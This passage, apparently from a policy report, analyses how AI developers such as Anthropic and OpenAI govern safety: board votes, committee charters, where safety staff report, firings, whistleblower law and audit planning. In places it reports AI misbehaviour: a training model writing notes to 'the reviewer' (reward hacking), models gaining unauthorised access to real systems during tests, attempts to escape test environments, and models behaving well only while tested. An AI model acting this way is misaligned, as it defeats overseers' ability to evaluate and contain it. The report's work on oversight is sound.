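They would probably start with the board's safety and risk committee. A Reuters report on KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The report does not mention any power for the committee to block a release. If the committee can only recommend, its members have two of the four votes needed for a board majority.

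The full board has seven members. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which is based on a September draft of the filing, the trust doesn't choose three of them: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and one person still to be named. I assume the worst case, in which all three want the release, and Delaware's default rule that a majority of the directors present decides.

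- If the trust's four directors all vote to stop the release, they win four to three.
- If one of the four disagrees, they lose by the same score.
- If one of the four misses the meeting, the vote is three to three. A tied motion fails, so the release goes ahead.
- If Dario Amodei leaves the meeting because of his interest in the outcome, the trust's directors can afford one absence (three to two) but still can't afford one dissenter (three to three).

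The trustees can't vote on the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing excludes them from daily management and setting strategy. NDTV Profit adds that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. They could replace a director who voted the wrong way, but within nine days they would have to agree among themselves, find a successor and trust that person to vote differently. They would also have to know about the dispute, and under the scaling policy they receive the Risk Report after the decision. The trust can therefore influence who sits on the board over months and years, but it is a weak check on any particular launch.

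The founders' 50.1% doesn't affect releases, because a release never goes to a shareholder vote. Public shareholders have no way to intervene. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, however they cast their own.

So a release stops if the chief executive changes his mind, if the officer turns out to have a veto, or if four directors act together. Four directors are a thin majority. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed out in an online comment that Jay Kreps left the board on 22 May, and tentatively counted three trust appointees among the remaining six directors. A check that relies on a majority of one should also have a deadline for filling empty seats.

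### Whether anyone can override the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard that a supermajority of stockholders could use before the listing. The required supermajority rose as the company's technology became more powerful. The details stayed private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

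Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. That would explain why Class E shares exist. Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Popular AI describes the matters they vote on as "specified protections".

The cover page of the filing does not settle the question. There Anthropic gives the trust authority over directors only "generally", without listing the exceptions or the limited matters on which employees vote. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's share goes away, to preserve "long-term flexibility", and Libnanews reports that the share has its own conditions for amendment. Some way to end the trust's powers therefore seems to exist. Mowshowitz's account of who can end them is plausible, but neither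 report confirms its details, and it is one reader's interpretation. He also calls one of the trust's board seats "trickier" than the rest, which matters because the trust has a majority of only one seat.

If he is right, the people who can remove the check are the executives it restrains and the staff who work for them. OpenAI's employees got a board decision reversed in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's could do the same by voting. That might be less destructive, since a vote takes time and has a threshold. The employees with the most votes would also be the ones who had given the most away, and they have less to gain personally from a rising share price. But a trustee who expected to lose such a vote would probably avoid the conflict.

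There is a serious case for letting somebody remove the trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares them to the independent board that oversaw the social mission of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 that board moved to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling there. Fried and Reiter argue that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted, and that the risk of a similar outcome explains why Anthropic adopted what they call a "kill switch" for investors.

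The comparison is fair about motives, since people with a mission and no money at stake can misjudge both the mission and the money. It is weaker about power, because the Ben & Jerry's board oversaw a subsidiary and the parent company could sell part of the business without its agreement, while Anthropic's trust picks most directors of the whole company. The ice-cream case could equally show that a guardian with partial powers is worse than one with full powers. And since the founders now outvote the public on general matters, investors may no longer control the switch.

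### Writing a charter for a safety committee

A board can vote to set up a strong safety committee without waiting for a new law. The committee's strength depends mostly on its charter, and the two companies have made different choices.

To be independent, a safety committee should have no executives as members, its members should receive a flat fee instead of shares, and the chief executive should have no say in whether they keep their seats. Three members is a sensible minimum, since a committee of two can deadlock. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no executives, but its nominating and governance committee includes one, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

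Overseers who are both expert and independent are hard to find, because few people understand the most capable models well and most of them have worked for the companies that build them. Christiano worked at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, before leaving in 2024. He may be the best-informed overseer at either company, but he is not a complete outsider. Anthropic's bodies have the opposite problem, too little expertise in AI safety. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought that the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but not the danger of losing control of AI systems. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Narasimhan does bring experience from an industry in which companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. A committee of three could reasonably have one specialist in AI safety,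 one person from a similar industry, and one who knows how to run a board.

A committee needs its own staff, because directors who meet every other month won't read 200 pages of test results themselves. One or two full-time analysts who report to the committee's chair would help, as would money to commission tests at short notice and computing power to run them. The budget also needs protection, because management could otherwise cut it during a dispute. Meta dealt with this by using a separate trust to fund its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its decisions about individual posts. The company still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

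The head of safety should meet the committee without other executives present at every session, and should be able to call its chair between sessions. This takes little effort, and in the example above, the Responsible Scaling Officer's objection would have reached the directors nine days before the release instead of weeks after it.

The committee also needs binding powers, and narrow ones work better than broad ones. Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company on a single post but can only advise it on general policy, so Meta can keep a rule even after losing a case over it. OpenAI's committee has better powers, because it can change safety procedures as well as halt a release. A useful charter might let the committee demand any test result, order a new test, and hold a model for 21 days, renewable with written reasons. The full board could lift the hold only by a recorded vote.

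Requiring the committee to approve every release would be a mistake. Members who sign off on each launch become part of management, and after approving ten models they will find it awkward to reject an eleventh that is no riskier, because that would suggest they were wrong to approve the others. A power to block releases leaves responsibility with the executives and still lets the directors step in.

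The charter, the members' names and how often they meet should be public. So should each decision to block something or attach a condition, after a delay of perhaps 90 days, though security details can be left out. This would address much of Aprill's complaint about how little companies have to publish.

### Making the committee compulsory

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as the people in charge want them to. Law professors Fan and Nguyen studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, and propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI Safety Committee. Under such a law, a cautious company wouldn't bear the burden alone, and a new chief executive or a disappointed investor couldn't negotiate the committee away.

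The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, is a precedent. It required every company on a US stock exchange to have an independent audit committee. That committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, takes anonymous complaints from employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Even controlled companies such as Anthropic have to comply.

One objection is that the state where a US company incorporates mostly governs its internal affairs. If Delaware required safety committees, a developer could move its legal home to Nevada or Texas, and states that earn fees from incorporations have little reason to be strict. A federal rule would avoid this, but one modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would reach only listed companies and miss private developers, however large. Lawmakers would do better to tie the duty to the models a company trains, for example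 to the amount of computing used to train them. That would also spare a ten-person startup that only builds on someone else's model.

Fried and Reiter's worry also applies here, since a legal mandate would spread guardians across the industry before anyone has shown that they help. This is a good argument against giving a committee control of the company, but a much weaker one against a power to hold one model for three weeks, because the worst likely result of misusing that power is a late product.

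The most damaging objection is that companies would comply on paper. They could appoint two busy directors, schedule four meetings a year and satisfy a law that only requires a committee. Such a law would add very little, because *Caremark* and the Blue Bell case already give boards a reason to have a committee, and the signatories of the White House Accord have promised one. To be worth passing, a statute would have to specify what the committee can demand, spend and stop.

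## Placing and protecting the safety staff

Safety staff write most of what a board safety committee reads, even if the committee can demand any document in the company. How early they see a model affects what they find, and they may report it less candidly depending on who decides their promotions. A developer can put them in the research teams that build the models, in a separate department with its own head, or in some mixture of the two.

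### Inside research or apart from it

Some problems are much easier to fix during training, and the people working most closely on the run are the most likely to notice them. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic saw that a model in training, Mythos Preview, kept writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. Testers who first saw the model after training might have missed the notes, or found them when the problem was much harder to fix.

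Testing a finished model can also miss serious problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this severe.

A safety engineer on a research team who thinks a training run should stop has to say so to the person who writes her performance review. That person may want honest advice and still be annoyed to get it two weeks before a deadline, so she has a reason to understate the problem. If she works in a separate safety function, her manager loses nothing when a launch slips and may have the authority to block it. But she then sees the model later, knows less about how it was made, and relies on the researchers to tell her what they changed.

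Where people work each day and who controls their careers are separate choices, though, and a company can combine them.

| | Inside research | Separate function | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | With the team that trains the model | With other safety staff | With the team that trains the model |
| Who sets pay and promotion | Head of research | Head of safety | Head of safety |
| Who can refuse | Head of research | Head of safety | Head of safety |
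| Likely failure | Staff soften their findings | Staff find problems too late | Researchers stop telling them things |

Suppose a developer has 60 safety staff and places 12 of them in the teams that train models. An embedded engineer attends the team's meetings and reads its code. The research lead can comment on her work in writing but doesn't rate it. The head of safety sets her pay and moves her to another team after 18 months, before most of her friends are on the team she has to criticise. The other 48 test models they didn't help build.

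Embedded safety staff are harder to manage when they report to a head of safety instead of the research team, because the head of safety rarely sees their work. She may end up rewarding whoever writes the most reports, and the research team can keep its real discussions out of the meetings she attends. If the chief executive alone sets her pay, she faces the same pressure that the arrangement was meant to remove from her staff. Bank supervisors recommend that the board approve the appointment and dismissal of a chief risk officer, and a developer could copy that rule.

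No frontier developer appears to have published a pay arrangement of this kind. The nearest examples involve outsiders. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a deal that gives staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices and internal tools, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. A developer can't promote or demote these people, but it still controls what they can see and publish. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

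### OpenAI's reorganisation

OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to research in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo, first reported by Wired, that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been head of alignment and a vice president of research, became vice president of research and safety, a role The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes as newly created. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, in place of Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

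Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made the safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This is the argument from Anthropic's February episode, and it is a good one. But shorter intervals are also a reason to have someone who can object that they are too short, and the passages Wired quoted don't address that.

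The newsletter writer aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen. So if Jain wants to refuse a model, the next two people above her are both responsible for research. Neither could be the independent monitoring executive in the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI would have to name someone else or show that its own arrangement works just as well.

A dispute over METR's access shows how the duties of the combined job can conflict. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Journal's report, Glaese wanted to be sure outside groups couldn't view OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR wouldn't see enough. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, and Anthropic withholds its model designs from METR too. But if OpenAI had had a separate head of safety,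 two executives would have argued the point, and someone above them would have known they disagreed.

About two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained why. That counts against the view that safety staff placed under research can never prevail, but it doesn't show what would happen if Jain wanted to stop a model and Glaese did not.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team

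OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that nobody seemed to have lost a job but that no single team now had "the whole picture".

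OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin added the denial to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment earlier. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

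Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree largely about whether sharing a boss makes those people a team. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the unit since arriving from Anthropic in February, would concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's statement named nobody whose whole job is preparedness. That matters when risks combine, because a model might fall just short of the worrying level in both cyberattack and self-improvement, and the two specialists could each correctly report that it was below their threshold. Somebody also has to assess what the model could do with both abilities. OpenAI could say that this is the job of Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, but Jain also runs the rest of the safety work, and the group reviews reports that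 others prepare.

OpenAI had dissolved several safety teams before this. Adnkronos lists Superalignment, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people, then AGI Readiness and, early in 2026, Mission Alignment. When Superalignment ended in May 2024, its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. OpenAI has also moved authority towards a committee. As the company was finishing its last Preparedness Framework, a spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said it had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group.

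The people have changed as often as the teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists among those who left Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. David Robinson, who helped produce OpenAI's published safety reports on its models, left in the autumn. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes him as writing that things were changing, "but I do not know whether we are changing fast enough". These exits are weaker evidence of a problem specific to safety because OpenAI's heads of revenue, operations and marketing left in the same year. They still do harm, whatever the motives, because a new or interim head of safety has had little time to earn the trust needed for others to accept a refusal.

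### Anthropic's temporary transfers

Anthropic moved far more people, and did so before its July incidents became known. In early April 2026 its security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features.

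Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a good design because it makes teams fix the problem rather than wait for a fixed return date. Anthropic hasn't said who decided whether a team had passed. The transfers were also temporary, so they put many of the company's staff on security work for a few months but didn't necessarily give security more influence over later decisions.

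The July incidents happened during evaluations, which Anthropic says the effort had overlooked, especially those that outside companies ran. Afterwards it paused external security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also halted some higher-risk training for several weeks and asked outside testers to adopt new rules, such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed. These are all controls on models, and Anthropic described no change to reporting lines or to who can refuse.

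Anthropic reports that in the spring its automated monitors were flagging faulty training exercises faster than people could judge them. In April it froze changes to these exercises for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whom those reviewers worked for. Reviewers who depend on the teams that own the exercises may be too willing to accept their explanations, while reviewers from outside may not know enough to reject a bad one. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the owners, which does more to help reviewers understand the exercises than to make them independent.

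### What the safety staff get

A company can fake a commitment to safety more easily in its organisation chart than in its budget. A safety function with real standing gets people, computing power and time even when other teams want them.

Headcount is the easiest of these to publish, but also the easiest to misread. If a company releases models twice as often, a team of 40 testers has to grow to 80 to spend as long on each one. The company could truthfully announce that it had hired 20 more testers and still give each model less attention. Chen's memo describes this kind of pressure. Job titles can also inflate the number, since engineers who stop a chatbot from being rude may count as safety staff alongside people who test whether it can help make a weapon.

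Computing power is a sharper test because research, product and safety teams all compete for the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its budget had never come close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, leaving nobody at the company responsible for obtaining the rest of what it had promised.

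Even if OpenAI had kept it, the promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by one date in 2023, so if the total later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to about 2%. It also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have left nearly all of the team's computing use to the last year and still said it was on course. A stronger promise would reserve a share of current capacity every quarter, make a named executive responsible for it, and have the head of safety report to the board how much was used. Some safety work needs no such promise. When monitoring runs alongside every model, as in the system OpenAI began building after the Hugging Face attack, the computing power it uses rises with the models' use, and nobody has to argue for it each month.

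The easiest resource to measure is the time safety staff have between receiving a finished model and its planned release date. An average can hide the important cases, so for each release the head of safety should record when testing began, how many planned tests staff had to drop, and whether the company delayed the launch to allow more time. If the company delays no launches in two years, either the tests found nothing serious or they started too late to affect the release date.

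### Staff who object

An employee who has lost an argument inside the company can go to the board, a regulator or the public, but each of these is risky for the employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most people would have signed under that pressure. A developer can remove the pressure by taking non-disparagement terms out of its contracts and never making earned shares conditional on signing one.

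Staff can also fall silent without a contract that requires it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and of the growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

A harder case arose in October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Its investigators examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, which OpenAI hadn't approved for such use. Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, through access she had asked OpenAI to remove. All three deny sharing confidential information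 with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job".

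Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is private. The three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable, and Balesni had taken a proposal on this to a board member and a senior executive. Retaliation is therefore possible, though not necessarily likely, and a company must be able to dismiss people who leak. The firings may affect other staff in the same way whether or not they were retaliation. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise concerns. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, cites the firings in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) as evidence against self-policing. His conclusion can hold even if OpenAI acted fairly, since nobody outside the company could check.

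A separate head of safety wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. It would be better to protect safety staff when they are dismissed. The company could withdraw someone's access the same day, but it would have to give written reasons, and an independent director would review the evidence within ten working days while the person's pay continued. Safety staff would then have a protection that most employees lack. A guilty person would get two extra weeks of salary, but that cost seems small. Korbak's own proposal, clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors, would prevent some of these disputes.

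### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, gives some of these employees legal rights. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use contracts to stop them. According to the bill's official summary on CalMatters, a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees.

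According to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company must tell staff about their rights in writing every year, update the person who made a report every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. This creates a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. However, a quarterly summary can easily reach the directors after the launch that prompted the report.

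The protections are also narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The Act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a product engineer or contractor who finds a problem. A company that spreads its safety work across research and product teams could make it less clear which of its staff the Act protects.

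The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the final law kept that threshold. An employee who finds that a filter fails one time in fifty has to guess whether that meets the threshold before reporting it. The Act does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom an employee may safely report.

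Proving retaliation is the other difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove it in a case like that of a senior OpenAI safety executive, who was fired in January 2026 within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee still has to hire a lawyer and wait for a court to rule.

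A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger, even if the conduct broke no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

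Some staff may do better by acting together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that US labour law already protects two or more employees who organise over working conditions, which can include auditing rules and the staffing of safety teams. The protection against dismissal is weaker when a strike has nothing to do with the workplace. But the essay's main argument is that top researchers are so hard to replace that a dozen could make a company negotiate by threatening to leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, also thinks that companies give way partly because they fear losing talent. Collective pressure depends on what most of the staff want, though. Most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back in 2023, and a majority may not want a delay.

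### Pay and the price of objecting

Most senior employees at these companies hold a good deal of stock, so a successful launch makes them richer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares and was preparing for a stock-market listing that might value it at up to $1 trillion. If a safety manager delays a big release in the months before a listing, every colleague may lose money and will know who caused the delay.

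Safety staff usually stand to lose more from being fired than from a fall in the share price. A safety manager might hold $4 million in shares, half already earned and half that she will receive only if she stays. If her objection delays a launch and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $200,000 on paper, but if the company fires her, she loses $2 million. Letting the unearned shares continue to accrue while a director reviews the dismissal would remove much of the immediate pressure, and a company could already write that into a contract.

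Shareholders have some reason to be careful because a serious accident would hurt the share price, and this is an argument for leaving the shares alone. But the shares can't fall below zero, while the people harmed by a pandemic or a failed power grid could lose far more than the company is worth. The gain from a launch also arrives within weeks, and the accident may never come.

Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove the conflict of interest, but many would move to research jobs or to a competitor that offered stock. Bonuses are easier to change. The safety team's bonuses should not depend on launch dates, and its head's bonus should not depend on revenue. Rewarding staff for each problem they find would also be a mistake, because they would report many minor ones.

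## Setting up internal audit and bringing in outside auditors

A head of safety with secure pay and direct access to the directors still reports on her own department's work. If her team's tests miss a danger, she won't report it, and part-time directors have no easy way of finding out. Internal auditors, the third line of the Three Lines Model, exist to tell directors about such failures. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how high the risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment.

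### What internal auditors could find

Schuett starts with developers' own safety tests, which can mislead. Developers may not have tested for some dangerous ability, and a laboratory result may not hold in real use. The people running the tests often built the model and want to release it, so they may play down a bad result without meaning to. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Auditors could ask how the team chose its tests, compare them with those of other developers, and sit in when staff discuss the results.

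Auditors could also check whether a company keeps to its safety framework. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model. A pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to conclude the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings and read documents to see whether staff are treating the framework as a formality.

Better information might also help the board in a crisis. Schuett cites OpenAI's 2023 board dispute as a cautionary example, but admits it's hard to tell what auditors would have changed. Auditors examine processes, and that dispute was largely about whether the directors could trust one person.

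Auditors can also hear from whistleblowers, though this is less usual. An engineer might think that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and her research lead might threaten to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the auditors, who don't work for the lead's superiors, and any dangerous technical details would stay inside the company. The audit team is also a sensible place for the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, because a channel run by management would discourage the people with the most to report.

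Schuett also acknowledges that audits can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Fixing those flaws and repeating the tests could have added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also be in the company's interest, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example only partly supports his argument, because investors were reacting to a visible embarrassment, and a model that makes a pathogen slightly easier to build may not hurt its developer financially for years.

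Executives can also capture the auditors, who may be formally independent but still depend on managers for goodwill, meeting invitations and perhaps their next job. Schuett recommends using outside reviewers as well. The board can help by appointing the head of audit, setting their pay and deciding on any dismissal itself.

The quality of an audit depends on the auditors' skills, and very few people know both auditing and frontier AI. A company can train auditors in AI or train AI governance staff in auditing, and Schuett suggests doing some of each. Until that training is done, the team may write confident reports that cover only what it understands, such as sign-off records.

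### Choosing what to audit

Gomez and colleagues draw four practical choices from this case: what to audit, who audits it, how often, and what the auditors may see. They sort what could be audited into models, the systems around them, and governance, and rate each on three costs.

| Subject | Typical question | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the pathogen filter still stop a determined tester? | High | High | Fast |
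| System | Would monitoring catch misuse, and could staff contain it? | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Did the right person decide, with the right information? | Low | Low | Slowly |
| All three together | Do the decisions match the technical facts? | High | Medium | Slowly |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are plausible. Findings about a model become outdated quickly because people keep discovering new ways past its filters, and auditing a model requires scarce specialists and secure access. Governance audits need little more than interviews and documents.

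That makes them tempting, but a company that did nothing else could easily fool itself. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had failed to patch.

OpenAI's September incident, in which staff wrongly expected a training run to stop by itself, is a good argument for auditing a developer's systems. An auditor who asked the team to stop a run as a drill would probably have found the mistake in an afternoon. Testing the model or reading a list of who may order a pause wouldn't have exposed it.

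### Choosing who does the work

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or keep a head of audit on staff who brings in specialists for particular jobs. Its own auditors know how the company works and keep confidential information inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An auditor who came from the safety team may also end up checking controls she helped design, so she needs a cooling-off period first.

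An outside firm can start quickly with a tested method, and it looks more independent. However, it knows little about the company's technology and may also want to sell the company consulting work. Gomez and colleagues think that an internal head of audit working with outside specialists gives the most flexibility but requires more coordination. A company can also switch between outsourced, shared and in-house audit. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

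Outside specialists can review a developer's work without seeing everything, as METR did with Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Gomez and colleagues note that it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the underlying evidence directly. Limiting access this way protects secrets, but the reviewer has to take some of the company's answers on trust.

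### Choosing how often, with a plan for one year

The board approves an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months. Professional standards require auditors to reassess the risks behind it at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Revising the plan mostly takes the head of audit's time, while the audits themselves take much more time and money. In most industries, auditors look at high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years.

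Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits frequent enough for governance but not for models. They suggest half-yearly or quarterly audits after a serious incident, and rapid reviews of a single problem, which take six to eight weeks and give less certainty. Automated checks can run continuously and would catch a broken log immediately, but they also need to be audited.

To estimate the staff needed for auditing, suppose a developer releases four models a year, close to the industry's usual pace, and the auditors examine each one.

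| Audit | Days each | Number per year | Total days | Total if releases double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 4 | 160 | 320 |
| System | 30 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Governance | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| All | | 7 | 240 | 400 |

An auditor works about 220 days a year after holidays and training, so the plan needs slightly more than one full-time person. If releases double, it needs nearly two. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford the extra salary, but scheduling is harder. Forty days of work takes one person eight weeks, and with eight releases a year, a new model appears every six and a half weeks. A lone auditor would finish each report after the next model was released, and would fall further behind each time. Two auditors working together would need four weeks per model.

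If the company hires nobody, the 80 days for systems and governance leave 160 days for eight models, or 20 days each. Management could still truthfully tell the board that auditors had examined every model.

The 40-day figure may also be far too low. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for an audit of one set of model tests or safeguards, and 80 for an audit of incident response. At those rates, the same seven audits would take 580 days, enough work for between two and three full-time people. Doubling the releases would raise that to 980 days, or more than four people.

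The auditors could instead examine four of the eight models in full, without announcing which ones beforehand, and spend five days on the records of each of the others. Under the assumptions that require less auditor time, this would take 260 days. They might miss a serious fault in a model they didn't examine in full, but every research team would have to keep its records in order in case its model was chosen.

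### Choosing what auditors may see

Internal auditors normally have a right to any information they need. At a frontier developer, that could include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore grade information by how dangerous a leak would be.

Sharing organisation charts and policies carries little risk, and there is no good reason to withhold them. Sharing internal procedures is riskier, because an attacker could use them to find a way round a control. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, but without them an auditor can only confirm that a good procedure exists, not that anyone follows it. An auditor who read only the incident policy would have missed one of the paper's invented findings, in which investigators can't reconstruct an incident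 because the company had already deleted the conversation logs under its normal retention rules.

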